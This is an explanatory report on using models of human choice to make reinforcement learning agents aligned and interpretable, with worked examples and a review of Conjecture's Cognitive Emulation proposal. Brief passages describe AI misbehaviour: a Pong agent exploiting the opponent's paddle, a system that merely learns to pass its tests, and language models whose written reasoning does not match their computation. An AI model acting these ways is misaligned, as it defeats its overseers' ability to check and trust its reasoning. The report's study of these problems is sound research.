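# Using models of human decision making to make reinforcement learning agents interpretable and aligned

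## What a cognitive model is and where it can enter a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Cognitive modelling is a branch of psychology that describes, in equations or computer programs, how people turn information into choices. The two fields share much of their mathematics. Agents work for, learn from and act among people, so their designers must assume something about how people behave. A cognitive model makes that assumption explicit and may make it more accurate. Researchers hope that combining the fields will produce agents that do what people want and whose decisions people can understand.

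### The learning loop

Suppose a household robot has to carry coffee from the kitchen to someone on the sofa, through a living room with a pale rug. At each moment the robot is in some state, which might include its position and whether the cup is full. It takes an action, such as a step forward or to the left. The environment, which is the room and everything in it, then returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The designer might award 10 points for reaching the sofa and subtract 2 for each step on the rug. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy over many trips to increase its total reward.

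The total reward matters more than the next reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, defines the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the robot a mild reason to hurry. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the robot would have no reason to set out for the sofa. Actions have values too. The value of a step to the left is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that step now and then follows its policy.

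This loop leaves out the person on the sofa, although she affects the problem in several ways. The reward function should express what she wants, she may scold the robot or push it aside, and she gets up and walks around. A board game's designer can ignore people because the rules define winning. But if the designer of a household robot leaves the rug out of the reward function, the robot will bring coffee quickly and dirty the rug.

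### Predicting a choice and describing the process behind it

*A framework for building cognitive process models* (Jarecki, Tan and Jenny, 2020) broadly defines a cognitive model as a simplified representation of a cognitive system, in words, diagrams, mathematics or code, that takes in observable information, transforms it and produces observable behaviour. An input-output model predicts only the choice, while a process model also specifies at least one intermediate stage, which leads to further predictions, for example about response times or eye movements, that researchers can test separately from the choice.

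One of their examples comes from a small bargaining game in which one player offers a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. According to the model, the responder accepts at once if the offer exceeds the proposer's own share. If it doesn't, she checks whether it was the larger of the two offers the proposer could have made, and accepts if so. Otherwise, she accepts only if she would have made the same offer herself. The model predicts which offers people accept, and also that decisions requiring more of these checks take longer. Another model of this kind, about choices between gambles, fitted people's choices well but did not fit studies of how they searched for information. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose under risk, is an input-output model by this standard. It multiplies subjective payoffs by subjective probabilities, but doesn't specify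 whether the mind transforms the payoffs first, the probabilities first, or both together.

This boundary is less firm than it sounds. When Jarecki and colleagues asked 62 researchers which of 116 published models were process models, their agreement score was 0.27, below the 0.60 benchmark for good agreement. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a human model is anything that predicts what people will do, and an agent can use one that contains no psychology. Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments, predicts behaviour better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, nonetheless call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it offers no account of the mechanisms of thought. That may matter little for a robot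 that only has to keep out of someone's way, but it matters when the robot has to explain itself in terms of somebody's reasons.

### Forward and inverse models

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, sort the uses of cognitive models by direction. A forward model predicts what a person will do from what she believes and wants. An inverse model infers her beliefs and wants from what she does. A robot that knows she wants a book from the shelf can use a forward model to predict her path and leave it free. If it sees her walk around the rug every time, it can use an inverse model to infer that she probably wants the rug kept clean. Inverse models depend on forward ones, because the robot can only judge which wish best explains the detour by working out how likely the detour would be under each wish.

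They argue that a useful forward model has to be accurate and has to generalise to untested situations. The field has mostly gained one by giving up the other. Expected utility theory, which says people pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value, makes a prediction for any situation, but people violate it, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. The catalogue of mental shortcuts and biases their work produced describes particular cases more accurately, but an engineer can't easily use it to predict which shortcut people will take in a new one.

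People also run inverse models of their own, a complication that engineers used to modelling physical systems may not expect. The person on the sofa watches the robot and infers what it is trying to do. Some roboticists therefore design "legible" motion, in which the robot alters its path so that onlookers can tell its goal sooner. People also alter their own behaviour when they know somebody is learning from it. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths review, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points and lost 2 points for stepping on some colours. When the researchers also asked participants to show an observer which colours were safe, the routes changed, and a standard learning algorithm recovered the point values better from these routes than from those of people simply doing the task.

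### Boltzmann rationality, the default model of a person

Nearly all the work on learning from people starts from one formula. If an option *a* has value V(a), the probability that a person chooses it is

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options *b* on offer, *a* included. In words, the probability is proportional to the exponential of beta times the option's value. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics, and the formula itself often goes by the name softmax. The number β is the rationality parameter.

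Suppose walking around the rug is worth 1 to the person and walking across it is worth 0. With β = 1, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so she takes the better route with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. With β = 3, they are 20.1 and 1, and the probability rises to 95%. At β = 0 she is equally likely to take either route, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better one approaches 100%. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale on which the values are measured.

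The formula makes claims about behavior that people could fail to fit, so it is more than a statistically convenient way to add noise to a perfect chooser. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, present it to psychologists as a simple model of decision making: people choose the most valuable option most often and occasionally make mistakes or explore. It also predicts that people make worse mistakes less often. If crossing the rug were worth −2 instead of 0, the person with β at 1 would do it only 5% of the time, down from 27%.

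*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains the exponential with an argument that goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. The value differences add while the ratios multiply, and if better options are always likelier, only an exponential function fits both.

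The assumptions do not always hold. If the two routes are equally good, the person takes each half the time. But if a second, nearly identical path across the rug is added, the formula gives each path a third, so her chance of walking on the rug rises from one half to two thirds although nothing about her has changed. Pitis therefore treats the independence assumption as compelling for separate options and wrong for similar ones. Boltzmann rationality models how people fail to pick the best option, but as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, it does not by itself model learning or exploring. It also does not cover errors that consistently go in one direction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) presses this last objection hardest, because psychologists have found many such errors and have richer theories to describe them.

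When an agent reasons backwards from actions to preferences, β determines how much it should conclude from each action. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the person cares about the rug (walking around it is worth 1, across it 0) or about speed (the reverse). She walks around. The robot should then be 73% confident that she cares about the rug if β is 1, and 95% confident if β is 3. With β at 1, it would need to see three detours to reach 95%. If the robot assumes she is more consistent than she is, it will therefore be too confident after a single observation.

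### Five places for a human model

A robot can use a model of this sort to infer people's goals from their behavior. It looks for the reward function that would explain what they do, a procedure known as reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. The evidence includes much more than deliberate demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes lined up neatly by the front door, which show that somebody cared enough to arrange them. Similarly, a person who hits the robot's off switch when she could have done nothing reveals that she prefers a robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

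A closely related use is interpreting feedback from people who are trying to teach the agent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, learns a reward function from people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. The formula it relies on, the Bradley-Terry model, is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). But feedback can also vary with the learner's skill. In one study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people gave a high reward to a novice agent for a moderately good action, and a low or even negative one to an expert agent for the same action, because the expert should have known better. An agent that took these rewards at face value would misjudge the action in both cases.

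A forward model can also stand in for the residents during training, which may take millions of trials, more than any household would tolerate. The model becomes part of the simulated environment, so the robot can practise with simulated people before it meets real ones. Recordings of past behaviour are a poor substitute because they can't show how people would adjust to what the robot does.

In all these cases the model describes somebody other than the agent. A designer can also use a theory of human choice to shape the agent's own choices. This is already routine in a modest form, since many reinforcement learning algorithms select actions by softmax, a rule also used to model human choice. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis uses similar axioms to prescribe how an agent should. More ambitious designs give the agent human shortcuts or human attitudes to risk. The danger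 of inheriting human bias is plainest in these designs, because an agent built to decide like a person may repeat the mistakes that an agent inferring her goals has to allow for.

Finally, a cognitive model can help explain an agent's decisions. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) modelled how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model passes each feature of a patient through a rule learned from the data, then combines the results in a fixed way, so a reader can follow the decision from start to finish. It matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models. If an agent uses such a model to make a decision, the model's steps can also serve as the explanation.

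### What "aligned" and "interpretable" mean

Researchers disagree about what "aligned" and "interpretable" mean, and more about "aligned". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a minimal view, on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want a system to conform to the norms that suit its social role, because people's preferences shift and conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still do not know what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, and that much research therefore defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This report uses that definition and adds that the behaviour must hold up in situations the training did not cover. An advantage of this definition is that experiments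 can measure whether a system meets it.

Here, an agent is interpretable when a person can find out why it acted from an accurate account of the computation behind the action, not a plausible story made up afterwards. The agent's reasoning does not have to resemble a human's. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can be fully readable and still seem unfamiliar. For example, several systems represent people's moral choices as a weighted sum of factors, while many people described rules with thresholds to interviewers.

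An agent can be interpretable without being aligned, or the reverse. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of the first in Pong, the video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can score well by watching that paddle and ignoring the ball. Ordinary neural network agents played well, and the usual maps of which parts of the screen mattered to them looked sensible. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, such an agent could not even catch the ball. The researchers had also built interpretable agents, which decide through readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and end in a decision tree. These agents were misaligned too, because they relied on the opponent's paddle, but the researchers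 could see this by inspecting them and correct it by deleting that one relation.

In the opposite case, a robot controlled by a network nobody can read brings the coffee and spares the rug in every room it ever enters. Its owner might be content, but she would have trouble knowing whether she should be, because a system that had merely learned to pass its tests could have behaved just as well so far. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason for looking inside the system.

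## Why models of human thinking are expected to help

Researchers who favour cognitive models think psychology could help a robot infer what its owner wants, and help the owner check the robot's reasoning and predict how it will fail. These hopes rest on separate arguments, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, a robot might infer its owner's wishes perfectly but compute in a way nobody could follow.

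### Behaviour reveals values only through an account of choice

Designers can't write down everything a person wants, so an agent has to learn some of it from what she does. But her actions depend both on what she wants and on how she decides what to do. If she walks across the rug, she may not care about it, or she may care but be looking at her phone. The agent can only choose between these explanations by assuming something about how people notice things, weigh options and make choices, and mathematicians have proved that behaviour alone can't determine which explanation is right. A designer who leaves psychology out still assumes some model of human choice, usually Boltzmann rationality, so it is better to choose a good one deliberately.

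Interviews about kidney transplants show how a poor account of human thinking can mislead. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that decides who gets a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their reasons as they went. The profiles gave each patient's expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity level, expected working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first pair around a conflict between two things the participant had said mattered. They took the other two pairs from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Participants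 split 14 to 6 on one of these two pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Suppose a model that adds up weighted factors is fitted to this participant's choice of a parent of one over a childless patient. It will give each child the same number of points, and so predict that the participant prefers a parent of four to a parent of one three times as strongly as a parent of one to a childless patient. The participant would see no difference between the two parents. The error comes entirely from the assumed decision process, and more choices of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. Other participants ignored small gaps in waiting time, or gave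 waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, which a model with fixed weights cannot represent.

The most serious objection is that people may have no settled values for even a perfect theory of psychology to recover. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, for example about whether dependents should count at all, and six were unsure of their judgements. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues address this difficulty in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the CogSci 2026 conference. They first ask what the target of alignment should be, given that values are hidden, depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. They also ask how interacting with AI systems changes people's values, because current methods treat those values as fixed.

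Models of human thinking could also clarify what human feedback measures. Psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant extra option can shift people's preferences, that a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, and that people often choose the first option that is good enough. The same distortions affect the ratings that companies use to train AI systems, but researchers have rarely applied this knowledge to how people judge free-form text.

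Defenders of the inference argument can reply that unstable values make psychology more necessary. An agent that treats every change of mind as noise will average a hasty answer with a considered one, whereas an agent with a model of how people deliberate might tell them apart. This reply is good but has limits. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a mix of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. A cognitive model could document the gap and perhaps explain it, but could not determine whether the agent should follow her stated values or her usual choices. Keswani and colleagues would show her the conflict and ask her which to follow.

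The argument shows that designers must model how people choose, and the interviews show that a common model is wrong about some people. But a richer model won't necessarily do better. Models that capture human reasoning well in one domain often fail in another, a limitation acknowledged in the position paper.

### People can check reasoning that resembles their own

People who rely on an agent need to be able to catch its mistakes. To do that, they need a true account of its reasoning that they can follow. If people follow familiar reasoning more easily, then an agent that reasons roughly as they do, and reports its reasoning truthfully, should be easier to check.

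The position paper makes this case most fully. It calls the property "cognitive alignment" and argues that some people, organisations and governments may refuse to let any other kind of AI act for them when the stakes are high. The weak point is the premise about familiarity, which Keswani and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested directly. Their evidence is indirect. People tend to interpret other minds by comparison with their own, and it takes effort to set one's own perspective aside. In one study they cite, dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. They also cite a finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI decisions to see whether people understand the explanations.

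To find out whether people want such systems, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and dropped eight who finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary systems. "Process-Hidden AI" could not accurately explain its decisions. "Machine-Reasoning AI" could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. "Human-Reasoning AI" could too, and was designed to reason like a thoughtful, informed person. The researchers asked whether participants could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning system if all three were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 86.6% said yes.

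That is a low bar, because imagining one scenario is enough to answer yes. Answers about 16 specific uses were more divided. A statistically significant majority chose human reasoning for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud. They leaned towards the hidden process, or had no preference, for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

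The survey went into more detail on kidney allocation and on self-driving cars in an unavoidable crash. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. Participants' top choice among six systems was a human-reasoning system that they could understand and adjust. A human-reasoning system that they could understand but not adjust came second, ahead of a machine-reasoning system that they could understand and adjust.

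The descriptions tilted the comparison by saying that the machine's reasoning was very different from the reasoning the participant "would want to use", which is close to saying that it was wrong. This weakens the ranking as evidence that people value likeness for reasons beyond the understanding it brings.

Another result points the other way. Participants rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, once for low-stakes uses and once for high-stakes ones, on a scale that the researchers scored from 0 to 5. All the ratings rose with the stakes, but deciding as the participant would rose least:

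| Quality of the AI | Rise in rating from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear, easily understood explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects for systematic errors or biases | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would | 0.37 |

The kidney interviews offer less support than the survey does. Only one participant explicitly objected that AI systems "don't think like me", and worried that they would rank priorities differently. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Participants worried mostly about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy. Several wanted a system unlike themselves, one that would be impartial and correct biases they suspected in their own judgement, such as favouring patients with children because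 they had children too. One participant looked forward to following the computer's answer without feeling guilty.

### What people want from an AI and what makes it safer

Neither study shows that a human-reasoning agent makes fewer or less harmful mistakes. The survey could not show this because it told participants to assume equal accuracy. It measured what would make people willing to use a system, and people can be willing to use a bad one. Keswani and colleagues say their results do not justify using AI in medical triage or war, even if it reasons as people wish. Critics argue that trust should depend on performance. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but their reply, that in some settings people will still want or benefit from an AI that thinks like them, is mainly about adoption.

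For safety, it matters whether people catch more errors when an agent's reasoning resembles their own. An experiment could test this by planting the same number of mistakes in two equally accurate agents, only one of them human-like, and counting how many reviewers find in each. The human-like agent's mistakes may well be no easier to find, because a reviewer who reasons as the agent does is likely to share its blind spots and may accept a step she ought to question. Systems that reason differently can sometimes catch what people miss, although the position paper cites evidence on both sides about whether this difference improves how well people and AI perform together.

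The best answer to this objection is that an agent should copy a person's reasoning at its best. The position paper refers to how she would decide when calm, rested and fully informed, and proposes tools that let her mark habits she doesn't want the agent to copy. This would remove some shared errors, at least those she can recognise. It also loses some of the original advantage, because the more designers idealise her reasoning, the less certain it is that she will find it familiar.

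We don't yet know how closely an agent's decision making must resemble a person's. Keswani and colleagues describe a study in which military medics were willing to delegate triage decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it stayed within a normal professional range. Medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put fellow group members first. An agent might therefore need to match people closely on a few points and only loosely on the rest, which would be much easier than reproducing a person's thinking in full.

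An explanation can also resemble human reasoning without describing how the model reached its decision. A language model that writes out its steps sounds like a person thinking, but researchers have found that these steps often diverge from the computation that produced the answer. Similarly, a model trained to follow written principles may cite one in its explanation, but nobody can reliably verify that the principle influenced the decision. In these cases familiarity does harm because it encourages people to trust the explanation without good reason. Keswani and colleagues therefore treat truthful explanation as a separate requirement alongside human-like reasoning. For safety, truthfulness has to take priority, because a reviewer can work through a strange but accurate explanation but can't use a false one to check the decision, however familiar it sounds.

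Even a true and familiar explanation helps only if the reviewer can judge it. Voudouris and colleagues' remaining research question is how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, now that AI systems outperform people in fields such as competition mathematics and coding. Designers could limit an agent to steps its user can follow, but this would make the agent less capable, a tradeoff that later sections examine.

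### Human-like systems should fail in familiar ways

People know from long experience roughly how much one person can do in a day and that tired people get careless. Laws, audits and contracts rely on these limits. If an AI system solved problems by human-like reasoning, its abilities should stay within the range these institutions were designed for, and it should fail in ways they can handle.

Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, made this idea its main research direction in February 2023 and called it Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. A CoEm system that played chess well was meant to do so "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It would follow the steps a strong human player takes and have roughly that player's limits, whereas a program that teaches itself chess by playing millions of games may win for reasons that no grandmaster could state.

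Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of thought rather than simulate the brain. Either neural networks or ordinary code could carry out these steps, as long as nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Builders were to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was, much as programmers using the language Rust must label code that lacks its usual safety guarantees. As a test, Conjecture suggested that in any safety scheme that relies on people, cognitive emulations should be able to replace those people without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

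The goal was a system with known limits, which Conjecture considered far easier to build than one with the right values. Conjecture did not claim that humans are inherently aligned, and it warned that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster. Five months later, its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the design more concretely, as libraries of small routines that each do one human-level task. Users could read and edit the steps, and a person would stay involved throughout. The company argued that if the design were implemented well, the main danger would shift from misaligned AI to people misusing AI.

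Critics found several reasons why a system that thinks like a human might not be as manageable as one. The largest is that human failures are familiar partly because humans are slow, need sleep and cannot copy themselves. A commenter on the post *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether a system with human-level abilities is still within the human range if it writes long texts in seconds and works around the clock. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* extends this point to groups. Our intuitions about societies assume that people need time to coordinate, so systems that coordinate much faster could make those intuitions useless and even "create a false sense of understanding". The same post also suggests that cognitive emulations might reshape society more mildly than other advanced AI would.

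The three readers also doubted that understanding a system today would reveal what it could do later. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not what she will be able to do at 30. The same problem arises with an interpretable agent that keeps learning. Other critics disputed Conjecture's premise about institutions, which was that people know how to build systems that are broadly beneficial and safe at human levels of ability. One commenter replied that we can't even build a corporation whose leaders behave well.

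In the chess example, even a program that played for human reasons might be no easier to understand than a human player, because strong players often see a good move before they can say why it is good. Conjecture's own notes class much of human intuition as Magic.

Conjecture could answer the point about speed by capping how fast its systems run, how many copies exist and how much they learn, and it did say that a careful user would keep the bounds in place. But then the caps and the readable design would provide most of the safety, and engineers could apply both to a system that thinks nothing like a person. The only added benefit of human-like thinking would be fewer surprises within the caps, which is plausible for narrow tasks that people already understand well.

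The company told the three readers that it planned to answer their questions in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a commenter later asked whether it still intended to. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024), Leahy and Alfour made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases, after a software platform, a new programming language, methods for combining many small AI programs, and a more controlled way of teaching models. They said they had done a fair amount of work on the final phase, but left their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day".

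The roadmap also contains a warning that a person can read any one part of a system and still lose track of what the whole will do. Leahy and Alfour admire Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. Its early programs had sensible names and purposes, such as crafting a chest or mining coal. Later ones were muddled, with a separate program for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal.

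Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture and was its chief executive until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The proposal, the introduction and the roadmap do not compare the failures of a cognitive emulation with those of people doing the same task, so the idea's central prediction is still untested.

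## Theories of human choice written as equations

Boltzmann rationality turns the values of options into probabilities of choosing them, but does not specify how a person arrives at those values. Most AI work uses the textbook calculation, which multiplies each reward by its probability, discounts it by a fixed proportion for each step of delay, and adds up the results. A person modelled this way makes only random errors. Psychologists and economists have developed theories in which people err in a particular direction, and AI researchers often borrow four of them: hyperbolic discounting, prospect theory, resource rationality and instance-based learning. Another theory, the drift-diffusion model, also predicts how long a choice takes. Designers can still put the values these theories produce through the softmax formula, so the theories can refine Boltzmann rationality without replacing it.

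### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting describes how people value rewards that arrive later. The inputs are the size of the reward, r, its delay, D, and a number k that measures the person's impatience. The output is what the reward is worth to her now:

V = r / (1 + kD)

Suppose k is 1 per day and she can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow. The 10 keeps its full value, while the 15 is worth 15/2, or 7.5, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are moved 30 days into the future, the 10 is worth 10/31, or 0.32, and the 15, now 31 days away, is worth 15/32, or 0.47. She now prefers to wait for the larger reward, but she will abandon that plan unless something holds her to it. When the smaller reward is one day away, both are worth 5, and after that she prefers the smaller one.

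The fixed discount factor used in ordinary reinforcement learning cannot produce this reversal, because it cuts the value of the 15 by the same proportion for the extra day, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away. Boltzmann rationality adds noise, which makes her choices between distant rewards more random because their values are small, but it never changes which option she favours. In the hyperbolic formula, the daily discount rate falls with delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives this rate as k/(1 + kD), which here is 100% per day at the start and about 3% per day after a month.

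*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a gym to show that the hyperbolic discounting formula does not fully determine behaviour. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once a person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, and a resolute person joins and exercises because she keeps to her original plan. A designer who adopts hyperbolic discounting therefore has to decide whether the person foresees her change of preference and whether she keeps to her plan, as well as how impatient she is.

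Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical questions such as whether they would take $500 now or $550 in a year. They tested for four main departures from the textbook model, including the reversal just described, and found all four in every country. Each appeared in 14% to 40% of participants, so an agent that expected everyone to show this reversal would be wrong about most people on this test.

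### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, set out to describe how people choose between gambles. The inputs are the possible outcomes, their probabilities and a reference point, usually the person's current situation, from which she counts each outcome as a gain or a loss. One function converts outcomes into subjective values, and another converts probabilities into decision weights:

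v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With α below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before. With λ above 1, a loss matters more than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. With γ below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability weight and adding the results gives the subjective value of the gamble.

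*Humanline* (2025), which applies prospect theory to the training of language models, gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100, which pays $60 on average. With the commonly used values α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and γ = 0.61, the win is worth 57.5 and the loss −129.5, with weights of 0.61 and 0.26. The weighted total is 1.2, so a person who chooses as the theory predicts would give up the gamble for little more than $1. A Boltzmann-rational person who cares about average winnings would usually keep it unless someone offered more than $60. The $1 figure is sensitive to the parameters, and lowering λ to 2 raises it to about $6.

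The weights also produce a pattern that no fixed attitude to risk can explain. With the same settings, a 10% chance of $25 is worth $3.70 to her, more than its average payout of $2.50, while a 90% chance is worth only $17, less than its average of $22.50. She therefore seeks risk when a gain is unlikely and avoids it when a gain is likely. Her attitudes reverse for losses, since she would pay $3.70 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25 but no more than $17 to escape a 90% chance. Researchers call this the fourfold pattern, and it would lead the same person to buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

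*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory to handle gambles with any number of outcomes. In the revised version, an outcome's weight depends on its rank. If the gamble above paid $100 with probability 20% and $50 with probability 60%, the $100 would get a weight of w(0.2), or 0.26, and the $50 would get w(0.8) − w(0.2), or only 0.35. This gives extreme outcomes more influence and middling ones less.

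### Resource rationality

Prospect theory describes what people do with a gamble without explaining why. Resource rationality starts from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. Its inputs are the mental procedures a person could use, the result she can expect from each and the cost of running it. She uses the procedure h with the largest value of

(expected result of h) − (cost of h)

The output of such a theory is a person's way of deciding, which predicts her choices, including her mistakes. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the resulting standard for judging a person, which is how well her way of thinking balances the quality of her decisions against the effort of reaching them.

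Suppose a shopper is choosing coffee from 20 jars. Comparing them all takes ten minutes and finds a jar worth 10 to her. Taking the first acceptable jar takes one minute and finds one worth 8 on average. If a minute of her time is worth 0.5, the thorough method nets 5 and the shortcut nets 7.5, so the shortcut is optimal even though it usually misses the best jar. If she were buying an espresso machine, and the same two searches found machines worth 100 and 80, the thorough method would be better, netting 95 rather than 79.5.

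Boltzmann rationality also predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But it spreads her mistakes over the jars according to their value, whereas the shortcut concentrates them on whichever good jar comes first. Under the shortcut, her choice changes if the shop rearranges the shelf, even though her tastes stay the same.

Resource rationality can also explain hyperbolic discounting. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020), which builds on earlier work by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, models a person who cares about later rewards as much as immediate ones but imagines them less precisely the longer the delay. When an estimate is unreliable, it makes sense to pull it towards what one would have guessed without it, which in this model is zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior beliefs, then multiplies a reward's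 estimated value by exactly 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay and k is the noise added per unit of delay, relative to how much rewards normally vary.

Gershman and Bhui add that people can picture the future more sharply if they make an effort, which is more worthwhile for larger rewards. People should therefore be more patient and more consistent when choosing between large sums. In existing data from 1,284 people, their model fitted better than the standard hyperbolic ones. In a new experiment with 221 people, a more flexible hyperbolic formula fitted best. But when the researchers varied the spread of rewards, a wider spread weakened the link between reward size and consistency and did not affect the link between reward size and patience, as they had predicted.

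The theory's weakness is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming that thinking takes whatever effort would justify it. The theory is therefore testable only when they measure that effort independently, which is easier with machines. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that measured a language model's effort on moral cases by the amount of text it generated. Following a fixed rule took little effort on every case and was accurate on the easy ones where the rule applied, but it often gave wrong answers on the hard ones.

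### Instance-based learning

People often have no stated odds to work from and rely on what happened before. Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues introduced instance-based learning in 2003 to model such choices. The inputs are a person's past experiences, or instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome, together with the times at which they occurred. The model values an action in three steps:

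- Activation: A_i = ln Σ (t − t_j)^(−d) + noise
- Retrieval probability: p_i = exp(A_i/τ) / Σ exp(A_m/τ)
- Blended value: V = Σ p_i x_i

In the activation formula, t is the present and the sum runs over every time t_j at which the person had experience i. Each repetition raises the activation, which then fades at a rate set by d. The retrieval formula is softmax again, applied to memories instead of options and summing over all the memories of that action. Blending averages the remembered outcomes x_i, giving more weight to those that come to mind easily. The model outputs the action with the highest blended value.

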